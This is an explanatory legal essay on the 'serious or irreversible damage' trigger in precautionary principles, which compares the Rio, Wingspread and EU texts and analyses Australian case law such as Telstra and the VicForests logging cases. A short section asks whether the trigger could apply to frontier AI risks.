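# Serious or Irreversible Damage as a Trigger for Legal Precaution, and Its Application to Frontier AI

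## What precautionary principles are and how they are built

A precautionary principle is a rule that scientific uncertainty about a threatened harm does not by itself justify failing to act against it. Such rules began in environmental law and later spread to public health and consumer safety. Scholars have counted at least 19 definitions, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Most versions have a trigger, the conditions that must hold before the rule applies. The best-known trigger, which states adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" about which full scientific certainty is lacking.

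Suppose a company wants to sell a new coating for the inside of food tins. Two rat studies find liver damage in the young of exposed mothers, and a third, larger study finds no effect. If the coating harms people in the same way, the harm will be grave and will appear in children born over the next twenty years. A study that could settle the question would take about as long. The regulator can approve the coating and wait, or hold it back on a suspicion that may be wrong. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *The Precautionary Principle* explains that whoever claims an activity could cause harm has traditionally had to prove it. Nobody can do that here, but a precautionary principle may give the regulator the power, or even the duty, to act anyway.

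### Prevention and precaution

If every study had found liver damage, and toxicologists understood how the coating caused it, a ban would be prevention, which is action against a harm whose cause and likelihood are already established. On the original facts, the same ban would be precaution. The philosopher Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, illustrates the distinction with parachutes. An aerobatics pilot who wears one is taking a precaution, since she hopes and believes that she won't need it. A skydiver who wears one to jump from 13,000 feet is not taking a precaution, because without it she would almost certainly die.

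As evidence accumulates, the response to a hazard can change from precaution to prevention, as it did with smoking. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee argues that governments missed their opportunity for precaution in the 1950s and 1960s, when smoking was a likely hazard. By the 1990s the harm was known and only prevention was possible.

Sandin argues that an action taken under uncertainty is a precaution only if there are good reasons for it, judged by a standard external to the agent. There must be good reasons to believe that the harm might occur, that the action would help prevent it, and that the harm is not already close to certain. Sandin gives the example of a factory worker who dances at the gates every morning to placate the evil spirits in a dangerous chemical. The worker wants to avoid harm, but Sandin denies that the dance is a precaution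 because the worker has no good reason to think it will help. Precaution therefore requires more evidence of harm than mere conjecture but less than near certainty, at which point the action counts as prevention.

Lawyers disagree about whether the top edge of that band matters. In *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (2009), Trouwborst accepts the distinction between prevention and precaution in theory. He quotes the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer, whose example of a known risk is Russian roulette, where the chance of death is a predictable one in six. But Trouwborst thinks the distinction doesn't hold in practice, because even a calculated risk leaves the outcome open, the calculation may rest on a misunderstanding of the causes, and states use the two terms interchangeably in their treaties. He concludes that in international environmental law the precautionary principle has absorbed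 the preventive one, so the duty to act applies whether or not uncertainty remains. Most of the difficulty is at the bottom edge of the band, and the dispute about the top edge changes little for the regulator with the tin coating, since nobody thinks that better evidence of harm weakens the case for acting.

### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists use "risk" and "uncertainty" more narrowly than most people do. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a decision under risk as one where we know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Under uncertainty, we know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under ignorance, we do not know all the possible outcomes.

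An example from the encyclopedia shows why this matters. A cautious option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while a bold option is worth 15 if they go well and 5 if they go badly. If the probability of things going well is 0.99, the cautious option has an expected value of 6.99 and the bold one 14.9, and hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the bold one. The bold option has the higher expected value whenever the probability of things going well is above one in nine. Without probabilities, a decision-maker cannot calculate the expected value of either option.

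One rule that still works is maximin, under which the decision-maker picks the option with the best worst case. Here that is the cautious option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That looks excessive, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from John Rawls: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The last two conditions are close to those in a legal trigger, which requires a harm that is bad enough and a threat that is credible enough.

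Legal texts use "uncertainty" more broadly than decision theorists do. In the chapter *Third Leg of the Tripod*, Trouwborst interprets the precautionary principle in international law as covering quantifiable risks, uncertainty in the strict sense, and ignorance. In this area of law, then, "scientific uncertainty" usually means only that the science is not settled.

### The four parts of a clause

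Sandin in 1999 and another philosopher, Neil Manson, in 2002 took precautionary clauses apart and came out with nearly the same pieces. Manson found three, which Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, set out: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Sandin's four "dimensions" are threat, uncertainty, action and command, so he separates what people are to do from how strongly the clause binds them to do it. Put together, a precautionary clause has this form:

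*If the damage condition and the knowledge condition both hold, then a certain response follows, with a certain force.*

The two conditions in the if-part are the trigger.

The **damage condition** sets how bad the threatened harm must be. Drafters can set it very low. The 1998 Wingspread statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whereas the Rio text requires serious or irreversible damage. Turner and Hartzell test the lower threshold with a gardener who puts a little weed killer on a kitchen garden, and it is hard to say whether that threatens harm to the environment. It can also be uncertain whether something is a harm at all. As they point out, people long believed that forest fires always harmed the environment, until ecologists found otherwise.

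The **knowledge condition** sets how much evidence of a threat a decision-maker needs before acting. Manson objected to the weakest version, which requires only that a catastrophe be conceivable. His objection follows a famous reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The reply is that God might instead punish people who believe for that sort of reason. Likewise, it is always conceivable that banning the tin coating will itself lead to catastrophe, so a rule with this trigger would require the regulator both to ban the coating and not to ban it.

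Critics also charge that precaution forces regulators to act on absurdly small dangers. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) illustrate this charge with an imaginary food additive, R&D Orange No. 17, that carries a cancer risk of one in 10<sup>19</sup> over a seventy-year life. They could find no authoritative version of the principle that would require a ban, and they suggest two ways to prevent such a requirement. Drafters can specify the degree of evidence needed, as Sweden's chemicals legislation of 1985 did when it required a "reasonable scientific foundation". Or they can add a *de minimis* rule, which sets a cut-off below which regulators ignore a probability. To apply this rule, a regulator doesn't need to estimate the probability, only to know that it is below the cut-off.

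The evidence threshold can also be set too high. The more evidence a clause requires before something counts as a threat, the less useful it is when the science is unsettled, which is when it is meant to apply. Turner and Hartzell call this the threshold problem, and they doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it implausible. Sandin and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that court cases and official guidance clarify vague rules over time, though they concede that in 2002 the precautionary principle had been clarified in this way less than its rivals. If they are right, case law is a better guide to a trigger's meaning than the text.

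The **response** can be anything from research to a ban. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, and repairing it afterwards. For the tin coating, these might be a ban, a process that binds the chemical more tightly, a limit on which foods may come in coated tins, and a fund to treat children who fall ill. The cautious response is not always obvious. The encyclopedia gives Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would do some harm to the animals that drink there. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

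| | Only the iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Under minimax regret, the options are compared by how far each could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. The largest shortfall is 5 for adding the iron and 7 for doing nothing, so adding the iron is the better choice. Hansson defends doing nothing as the precautionary choice, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. People who agree that the trigger is met can therefore still disagree about what precaution requires.

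The **strength of command** is how strongly a clause calls for a response. A clause may require action, permit it, or, more weakly still, only rule out an argument against it. Sandin and colleagues read the Rio text in the weakest sense. On their reading, it stops states from citing a lack of full certainty as a reason for delay and does little else, so a government that delays for another reason has not broken it. Trouwborst reads the same words as a duty, because a ban on postponing measures presupposes that states must adopt them. He also links the strength of command to the damage condition. In his view of customary international law, a state has the right to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern about *significant* environmental harm, and an obligation to act when that harm would be serious or irreversible.

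### What depends on the trigger

The trigger is the point at which a legal system no longer requires proof of harm before acting. In the encyclopedia's example of asbestos, regulators disregarded the possibility of lung disease because no one had proved the causal link, and by the time it was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The harm done by waiting for evidence depends heavily on whether the damage can be undone. If the tin coating caused an illness that cleared up once people stopped eating from the tins, the regulator could approve it, watch for cases and withdraw it if they appeared, and the harm from a mistake would be limited. If the liver damage is permanent, the children whose injuries settle the question will not recover. Bobbert (2025) argues in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective* that preventing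 a disaster usually means acting before the damage, especially when it would be irreversible. Gee describes some near misses of this kind. Between four and seven cases of very rare cancers or of reduced sperm were enough to bring prompt regulation of the hormone drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. Regulators acted quickly by the standards of the field, but only after people had been harmed.

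A low trigger can also cause harm. Sandin gives the example of a developing country that restricts pesticides to protect the environment and thereby raises the risk of crop failure and famine. Similarly, regulators might replace a chemical that may damage the nervous system with one that turns out to be more carcinogenic. On Sandin's analysis, this keeps happening because a precaution is always against some particular harm, and it may leave other harms untouched or make them worse.

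### Origins

Accounts differ on where the principle started. Sandin and colleagues trace it back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s and the term *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight" or "taking care in advance". IISD credits Sweden, where a 1969 environmental statute let the authorities restrict or ban an activity on the mere risk of a hazard and reversed the burden of proof. Both accounts can be right if Sweden had the earlier statute and Germany supplied the name. IISD finds the first international trace of the principle in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, a non-binding UN declaration, and then in the ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987. According to Trouwborst, the principle first explicitly entered intergovernmental affairs at a 1987 conference on the North Sea. Within five years states had accepted it almost universally, and in 1992 they included it in the Rio Declaration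 as Principle 15.

### The question about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which people use for tasks such as writing, programming and research. It has little in common with North Sea pollution, and Trouwborst argued in 2009 that the precautionary principle in general international law protects only the environment, so it would apply to AI by analogy or through separate rules. People ask whether the trigger fits AI because the evidence resembles that on the tin coating. The harm observed so far is limited compared with the harm people fear, and some of the feared harms could not be undone. Examples are an epidemic started with a model's help and a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. At first sight, such harms easily meet the damage condition, and the knowledge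 condition is the harder one to meet.

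## The Rio, Wingspread and European Union texts compared

Of the three best-known statements of the precautionary principle, only the Rio Declaration contains the full phrase "serious or irreversible damage". The Wingspread statement sets a much lower threshold, and the threshold in European Union law depends on how much protection the authorities have decided to give.

### Rio, 1992

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says that states are to apply the "precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. The trigger, in the principle's second sentence, is "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Where such threats exist, states may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

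The word "threats" means that the damage need not have begun. The principle does not specify how likely a threat must be, or how much evidence is needed for something to count as one.

The Rio Declaration uses other words for harm outside Principle 15. Principle 2 makes states responsible for "damage" to the environment of other states, with no adjective. Principle 17 requires an impact assessment for activities "likely to have a significant adverse impact", and Principle 14 concerns substances that cause "severe environmental degradation". "Serious" might lie between "significant" and "severe", but the declaration never ranks them. The difference between "likely" in Principle 17 and "threats" in Principle 15 is clearer. A project that will probably do moderate harm needs an assessment but may not meet the Principle 15 trigger, while a project with an uncertain chance of doing grave harm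 may meet the trigger without needing an assessment.

The "or" in "serious or irreversible damage" also matters. If an oil spill kills most of the life along a stretch of coast, but the coast recovers within ten years, the damage is serious but not irreversible. If a quarry destroys the only site of a rare moss, the loss is permanent, though many people would hesitate to call it serious. The threat of either would meet the damage condition in the Rio wording, but neither would if the wording were "serious and irreversible".

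Lawyers sometimes replace the "or" in "serious or irreversible damage" with "and", apparently without noticing. *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023), a commentary on a court case by the Australian law firm Maddocks, gives the statute's wording correctly with "or" but then paraphrases the condition as "serious and irreversible damage". Trouwborst writes "and/or", which keeps the Rio meaning. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2024 called precaution all the more necessary given the "serious and irreversible damage" that greenhouse gases may cause. The tribunal was describing that particular damage, so its "and" need not raise the threshold for other cases.

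The word "postponing" in the principle decided a case in Australia, whose Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 contains a near copy of the Rio sentence. In 2023 a campaign group asked the Full Federal Court to overturn the approval of a ring road in Western Australia. The works would cover about 300 hectares, a third of it native vegetation, and the decision-maker had applied the precautionary principle to only one of the protected species there. All three judges dismissed the challenge, but they disagreed about the principle. Two read "postponing" literally and reasoned that approving or refusing a road does not postpone a protective measure, so the principle does not apply directly to the decision and the decision-maker need only keep it in mind. The third saw "no real difficulty" in treating a refusal as a measure to prevent environmental degradation.

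Maddocks calls the majority's reading restrictive and notes that it differs from the practice of the New South Wales environment court. If other courts adopted the majority's reading, a clause modelled on Rio would have much less effect in licensing systems, where the usual question is whether to allow an activity to start.

The last limit in the Rio sentence is "cost-effective". A measure is cost-effective if it achieves a given aim at the lowest cost, whether or not its benefits exceed its costs. A government can therefore accept that the trigger is met and still reject a measure because a cheaper one would achieve the same aim. States kept this limit in the 1992 climate convention and expanded it, so that measures should secure "global benefits at the lowest possible cost". The biodiversity convention of the same year and Australia's 1999 Act leave it out.

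### Wingspread, 1998

The Wingspread statement is named after the Johnson Foundation's headquarters, where the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 people for three days in January 1998. The participants included people from Greenpeace, a steelworkers' union and Sweden's chemicals inspectorate. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), has no legal force of its own.

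The operative sentence of the Wingspread statement applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the sentence protects human health in its own right, as well as the environment. It also calls for precautionary measures and does not require them to be cost-effective, whereas the Rio sentence only removes one reason for delay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats Rio as the weaker of the two.

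The Wingspread sentence may be narrower than Rio's in one respect. It covers cases where "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Rio refers to a lack of "full scientific certainty", which could also include doubt about how large the damage would be or how many people an activity would expose to it. The Wingspread sentence was probably not meant to exclude such doubts, but its wording fits them less well.

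The next sentence of the Wingspread statement places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". Rio has no such rule. The Wingspread sentence doesn't specify what the proponent has to prove, but SEHN wrote in its announcement of the conference that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness" and answer for any damage. Harmlessness is much harder to prove than an acceptable level of risk. Taken literally, this rule would require Turner and Hartzell's gardener to prove that a little weed killer on a kitchen garden harms nothing.

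The Wingspread preamble uses stronger language about damage than the principle itself. The signatories refer to cancer, asthma, birth defects, extinctions and climate change, and find the damage to people and the environment "of such magnitude and seriousness" that new principles are necessary. That seriousness is their reason for adopting the principle, but someone who applies it to a new solvent does not have to show that the solvent threatens damage on that scale. The preamble also calls for a precautionary approach "to all human endeavors", which would include software. But Howard, in *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, locates the core of the statement in its final two paragraphs, where the threatened harm must be to health or the environment.

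### The European Union

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) bases environmental policy on "the precautionary principle" and lists the principle of preventive action separately. At least within EU law, that separation fits badly with Trouwborst's view that precaution has absorbed prevention. The article also requires the Union to consider the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting, but it does not define precaution. Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, finds only one definition in EU legislation, in Article 7(1) of the General Food Law, which allows provisional measures when an assessment has identified "the possibility of harmful effects on health" and scientific uncertainty persists.

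The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a fuller test. The document is guidance, and the Commission states that it does not modify the treaty or EU legislation. The test requires a preliminary scientific evaluation to show "reasonable grounds for concern" that potentially dangerous effects on the environment, or on human, animal or plant health, may be inconsistent with the level of protection the Union has chosen. States had already used the phrase "reasonable grounds for concern" in the 1992 OSPAR convention on the north-east Atlantic, which the Commission quotes in an annex.

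The reference to a chosen level of protection makes this damage condition different in kind from Rio's. Suppose one government decides that food packaging should expose children to no avoidable risk of liver damage, and another tolerates a small risk to keep food cheaper. The same two rat studies on the tin coating could meet the test in the first country and fail it in the second. The European Commission accepts this consequence and calls the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political". Leonelli points out that a society may accept a high risk in one case and refuse a lower one in another.

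The Communication includes severity and irreversibility only as factors to assess in the scientific evaluation, which should cover the extent of the possible damage and its "persistency, reversibility and delayed effect". A threat of moderate, temporary illness would probably not meet Rio's damage condition, but it could justify precaution in the EU if the chosen level of protection were high enough.

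Leonelli also prefers the Communication's knowledge condition to the one in the General Food Law. The Communication's condition applies where scientific information is "insufficient, inconclusive, or uncertain". She argues that these words cover doubt about whether a product has a dangerous property, doubt about how much of the product reaches people, and conflicting results from different assessment methods.

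The Commission would put the burden of proof on producers in far fewer cases than Wingspread would. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, EU law already treats a product as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For products that need no prior approval, the authorities may shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission refuses to make this a general rule.

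The table lists these texts alongside other instruments with similar clauses. The Cartagena Protocol is a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds.

| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | "serious or irreversible damage" | Lack of "full scientific certainty" | No postponing cost-effective measures for that reason | No rule |
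| Climate convention, Article 3(3) (1992) | Same as Rio | Same as Rio | Parties "should" take precautionary measures, with regard to cost-effectiveness | No rule |
| Biodiversity convention, preamble (1992) | "significant reduction or loss of biological diversity" | Same as Rio | No postponing measures for that reason | No rule |
| OSPAR convention (1992) | Hazards to human health, harm to marine life, damage to amenities, or interference with other uses of the sea | "reasonable grounds for concern", even without conclusive evidence of cause | Preventive measures "are to be taken" | No rule |
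| Wingspread statement (1998) | "harm to human health or the environment" | Some causes and effects "not fully established" | Precautionary measures "should be taken" | On the proponent |
| Australian federal Act (1999) | "serious or irreversible environmental damage" | Same as Rio | No postponing measures for that reason | No rule |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10(6) (2000) | "potential adverse effects" on biodiversity, also considering human health | Too little information about the extent of the effects | The importing state may still take a decision to avoid or minimise them | No rule |
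| Commission Communication (2000) | Potentially dangerous effects inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | "reasonable grounds for concern" after a preliminary scientific evaluation | A political choice, from no action to a ban | Case by case, unless the product needs prior approval |
| EU General Food Law, Article 7(1) | "harmful effects on health" | A possibility, with uncertainty persisting after an assessment | Provisional measures "may be adopted" | No rule |
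| EU Treaty, Article 191 | No definition | No definition | Environmental policy "shall be based on" the principle | No rule |

The climate convention is a treaty, yet it uses the weaker verb "should" where the Rio Declaration, which is not a treaty, uses "shall". The Commission's Communication reproduces Principle 15 twice and mistakenly changes the opening "shall" to "should" in the second copy.

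### Whether precaution binds every state

A state that has joined one of these treaties has accepted the clause in it, whatever legal force that clause has. For other states, the main question is whether precaution is part of customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. A customary rule binds states without their signature, except those that persistently objected while it was forming.

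The European Commission said in 2000 that precaution had become "a full-fledged and general principle of international law". The Commission had an interest in the question, since the European Communities had recently defended their restrictions on hormone-treated meat at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Appellate Body had been more cautious in its 1998 *Hormones* ruling, where it considered that the principle, "at least outside the field of international environmental law", still awaited authoritative formulation. In 2006 a WTO panel in the *Biotech* case, about the approval of genetically modified products, found the legal debate still open. It noted that no international court had yet recognised the principle as customary law, but neither the panel nor the Appellate Body held that it lacked that status.

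The seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal went a little further in 2011, when it saw "a trend towards making" the precautionary approach part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues also cite a leading textbook by Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and others, who find enough state practice for "a strong argument" that precaution is already customary law. But they acknowledge that states have "no clear and uniform understanding" of what the principle means.

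That concession weakens the case for custom, because a customary rule needs some content that states agree on. The damage conditions in the table range from "serious or irreversible damage" down to "potential adverse effects", and the responses range from requiring action to merely permitting it. The best case is for a modest rule close to Rio, under which uncertainty alone does not excuse a state from acting when environmental damage may be serious or irreversible. Some treaties, such as OSPAR, set lower thresholds, but they bind only the states that joined them. The Wingspread threshold, with its general reversal of the burden of proof, has much less support as custom.

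A state may also owe precaution as part of due diligence, the duty to take all reasonable steps to prevent harm. The seabed chamber took this view and found that the duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". On this reasoning, a court can require precaution without deciding whether the precautionary principle is itself customary law.

### Whether it reaches beyond the environment

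Principle 15 begins with protecting the environment and ends with preventing environmental degradation. Druzin and colleagues argue for a wider reading, partly because Principle 1 of the declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". They conclude that precaution originated in efforts to protect human health and life. Principle 1 is good evidence of why states wanted to protect the environment, but it doesn't change what Principle 15 covers. An industrial process that injured workers but caused no pollution would still fall outside its wording.

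EU courts have taken the principle further. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's ban on British beef exports, imposed because of mad cow disease. The court held that where the "existence or extent" of a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions need not wait until its "reality and seriousness" become fully apparent. It drew support from the treaty's environment title, which includes human health among its aims. The ruling also goes beyond Rio's wording because an EU institution may act while the seriousness of the risk is itself in doubt.

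The treaty mentions precaution only under environmental policy. But in *Artegodan*, a group of cases that began in 2000, the EU's lower court held explicitly that precaution also applies to protecting health and consumer safety, "in all the Community's spheres of activity". This largely settles, within EU law, whether precaution extends beyond the environment.

International law is less settled. Sands and Peel see wide support for precaution across many subjects and give it a role outside the environmental field. Several treaties support them, including those on toxic chemicals and modified organisms. The WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health also lets a member adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, and the Appellate Body in *Hormones* saw the precautionary principle reflected in that rule. Their disagreement with Trouwborst is smaller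 than it looks, because he confines the principle to the environment only in *general* international law. He can accept all these treaties and still maintain that a state outside them has no precautionary duty over health or technology. Refuting him would require evidence that states consider themselves bound in those fields without a treaty, and the *Hormones* and *Biotech* rulings do not provide it.

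Druzin and colleagues need the wide reading because they argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law that now extends to threats to human existence, and the alarm among leading AI experts is enough to meet the Rio trigger. But the treaties they cite to support this extension cover things like chemicals, organisms and food, and a court might or might not accept the analogy to software.

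Their second argument, from human rights, depends less on precaution being customary law. States already have a duty to protect life, and a court can use precaution to interpret that duty. The European Court of Human Rights did something similar in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). It drew on the Rio wording when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public about them. The duty came from the human rights convention, so precaution did not have to be customary law.

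The EU's wider scope would cover some AI harms more easily than others. An epidemic started with a model's help would threaten health, which *Artegodan* plainly includes. An AI-assisted attack that emptied bank accounts but injured nobody would be much harder to fit under health, consumer safety or the environment, however serious the losses.

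## How courts decide whether damage is serious

None of these texts defines "serious", so judges have had to work out its meaning case by case. The fullest attempt is *Telstra Corporation v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), which arose from a dispute about mobile phone reception in a Sydney suburb. Lawyers widely regard the judgment as Australia's most extensive analysis of the precautionary principle, according to Estcourt's *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*.

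### The phone mast in Cheltenham

The phone company Telstra wanted to improve poor mobile coverage in the suburb of Cheltenham by putting two panel antennas on the roof of the local recreation club. The club agreed and council officers recommended approval, but some residents feared that electromagnetic energy from the antennas would harm their health, and the council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, where the chief judge, Brian Preston, could decide the application afresh with all of the council's powers (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006, *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*).

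The planning statute did not explicitly require decision-makers to consider the precautionary principle, but Preston held that their duty to consider "the public interest" was wide enough to include it. He then held that the principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. Uncertainty about a trivial harm does not trigger the principle, and a grave harm that is more or less certain to happen calls for prevention rather than precaution. Maddocks suggests that the majority's reading of "postponing" in the ring-road case adds a third condition.

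In *Telstra*, the company's expert witnesses and a court-appointed expert agreed that the emissions "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The emissions also complied with the public safety standard, according to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The council relied mainly on objectors without scientific expertise, who argued that the court should apply the precautionary principle whether or not the antennas met the standard. Preston found no evidence of a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so the principle did not apply, and he granted consent with conditions.

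The principle refers to environmental damage, but Preston also considered whether the antennas threatened the residents' health. So in New South Wales, at least, the test has included harm to people.

In *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, a talk to Queensland officials about firefighting foam, Preston (2017) lists other phone mast cases that ended the same way because the emissions were well below the safety standard. He also acknowledges that the legal scholar Jacqueline Peel objects to assessing the threat and the uncertainty separately. Her objection has some force, because a court that first decides from current science whether there is a threat may never ask how complete that science is. Preston accepts that the two conditions are related, but separates them to make the principle easier to explain. In Cheltenham the separation probably made no difference, since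 the residents had no scientific evidence on either point. It would matter more if a safety standard were new and based on little research, because meeting it would show much less about the threat.

### The eight factors

Preston listed eight factors that may bear on whether threatened damage is serious or irreversible. Each calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Factor | Evidence that bears on it |
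|---|---|
| Spatial scale, from local to international | Maps of the affected area, or models of how far the harm would spread |
| Magnitude of the impacts on natural and human systems | Estimates of how many people, animals or habitats the harm would reach, and how badly |
| Perceived value of the threatened environment | Conservation listings, and testimony from people who use or study the place |
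| Timing and persistence of the impacts | Long-term monitoring, and data on how long the harm takes to appear |
| Complexity and connectivity of the impacts | Studies of knock-on effects, such as the loss of old trees on which several species depend |
| Manageability, including whether acceptable means are available | The record of similar controls elsewhere, their cost, and whether the people affected would accept them |
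| Level of public concern, and its rational and scientific basis | Surveys and objections, together with the research behind them |
| Reversibility, and the time, difficulty and expense of reversal | Records of recovery from similar damage, and estimates of the cost of restoration |

Preston did not weight or rank the factors, so two judges could apply them to the same facts and disagree. *Telstra* does not show how to combine them either, because the experts had ruled out any health effect, so there was no damage to assess for scale or persistence. Preston therefore hardly needed the list to decide the case, and it served as guidance for later ones.

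The list also combines seriousness and irreversibility, which the "or" in the Rio wording separates. A judge who weighed all eight factors together might wrongly dismiss a threat of grave damage because the damage could be reversed. Mondaq's *Rozen v Macedon Ranges Shire Council* reports that, in a 2010 dispute over new development in a drinking-water catchment, the Supreme Court of Victoria confirmed that a risk of serious damage is enough even if the damage is not irreversible.

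Unlike the other factors, public concern doesn't change how bad the damage itself is. Liver damage is just as bad for the patient whether or not the neighbours worry about it. Concern may still be relevant as a sign of how much people value what they could lose, but Preston limits it by asking whether it is rational and supported by evidence. In Cheltenham the concern was strong, but he found it had no reasonable basis in evidence and gave it little weight. On this approach, public fear can add to the seriousness of a threat only if evidence supports the threat.

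Manageability has probably had more effect on outcomes, since a developer can use it to argue that no serious threat remains. Preston cites *MyEnvironment v VicForests* (2012), in which the Supreme Court of Victoria held that logging posed no real threat of serious or irreversible damage because of existing measures to protect threatened animals. An appeal failed the following year. This reasoning works well if the measures are known to be effective, but if that is in doubt, a court that relies on them to decide whether a serious threat exists assumes away part of the uncertainty the principle is meant to address.

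### Brown Mountain

In another Victorian logging case, *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests* (2010), the state's Supreme Court found that the trigger was met. VicForests, the state's timber business, planned to log four blocks of old-growth forest in the valley of Brown Mountain Creek, the largest about 43 hectares. A conservation group sued to stop the logging, relying partly on the state's code of practice for timber production, which required VicForests to apply the precautionary principle in its operations.

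The group's lawyers tried to loosen the trigger. They argued that the threat and the uncertainty were "integral components" of the principle and not preconditions that the group had to establish. Justice Osborn rejected this and adopted Preston's analysis from *Telstra*, including the eight factors. He reduced the case to five questions:

1. Is there a real threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment?
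2. Is there material scientific uncertainty about it?
3. If so, has VicForests shown that the threat is negligible?
4. Can adaptive management, which means adjusting the operation as new information comes in, address the threat?
5. Is the measure that the group wants proportionate to the threat?

Unlike the objectors in Cheltenham, the group had scientific witnesses who gave direct evidence about the threats to particular species. Osborn concluded that the precautionary principle required further field surveys for two endangered frogs and for the spot-tailed quoll, a carnivorous marsupial. He also concluded that VicForests had to wait until existing reviews of the areas set aside for two owl species were finished. He granted injunctions to enforce this, but none of the precautionary measures permanently banned logging in the valley.

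The group won its claims about some other animals without relying on the precautionary principle. The evidence established that the long-footed potoroo, a small marsupial, lived in the blocks, so a specific rule required VicForests to set aside habitat for it. The same was true of two species of glider living there at exceptionally high densities. The precautionary principle was useful for the frogs and the quoll because nobody had established whether they lived in the blocks.

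Osborn treated the threat to each endangered species as a separate question of fact, so the value and vulnerability of what might live on the site could outweigh its small size. The site covered only a few dozen hectares, and the damage might have looked minor on spatial scale alone. This approach also limited what the group could win. The group claimed that VicForests was breaching the principle generally by failing to survey old-growth forest before logging it. Osborn agreed that surveys were "highly desirable", but he required evidence about these blocks and these animals. He also accepted that the authorities had already placed very large areas of East Gippsland in reserves, which made a general failure of precaution harder to show.

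Osborn's questions place adaptive management after the trigger, whereas the court in *MyEnvironment* considered protective measures when deciding whether there was a threat at all. The order matters because it affects who has the burden of proof. The objector has to show that a serious threat remains despite the protections, until both conditions hold and the developer has to show that the threat is negligible.

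Victorian courts have continued to apply the principle to logging. In June 2023, the Court of Appeal dismissed VicForests' appeal in *VicForests v Environment East Gippsland Inc & Anor*, a case about greater gliders and yellow-bellied gliders. Two conservation groups had asked for orders that would, in substance, stop logging unless VicForests first took certain steps to comply with the code (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2023).

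### "Significant" harm in the climate opinion

International law also has a lower threshold, *significant* harm. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), at the request of the UN General Assembly, gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025) confirms that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that a risk of such harm is enough to trigger the duty. The standard of conduct is due diligence. Precaution helps determine how careful a state has to be and has no separate trigger.

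Suppose a factory's discharge might halve a neighbouring country's fish catch for two years, after which the river would recover. Most people would call that damage significant, but it is reversible, and a court might hesitate to call it serious. It might therefore not meet the trigger in the Rio wording, although the customary duty would already require the factory's state to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

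This seems to conflict with Trouwborst's view that customary international law obliges a state to take precautions only against serious or irreversible harm. The two positions can both hold if the ICJ's duty to prevent harm is separate from the precautionary duty he describes. But in that case, a government that waited for a threat of serious damage before acting could breach the duty to prevent significant harm, even if it had followed the Rio sentence exactly.

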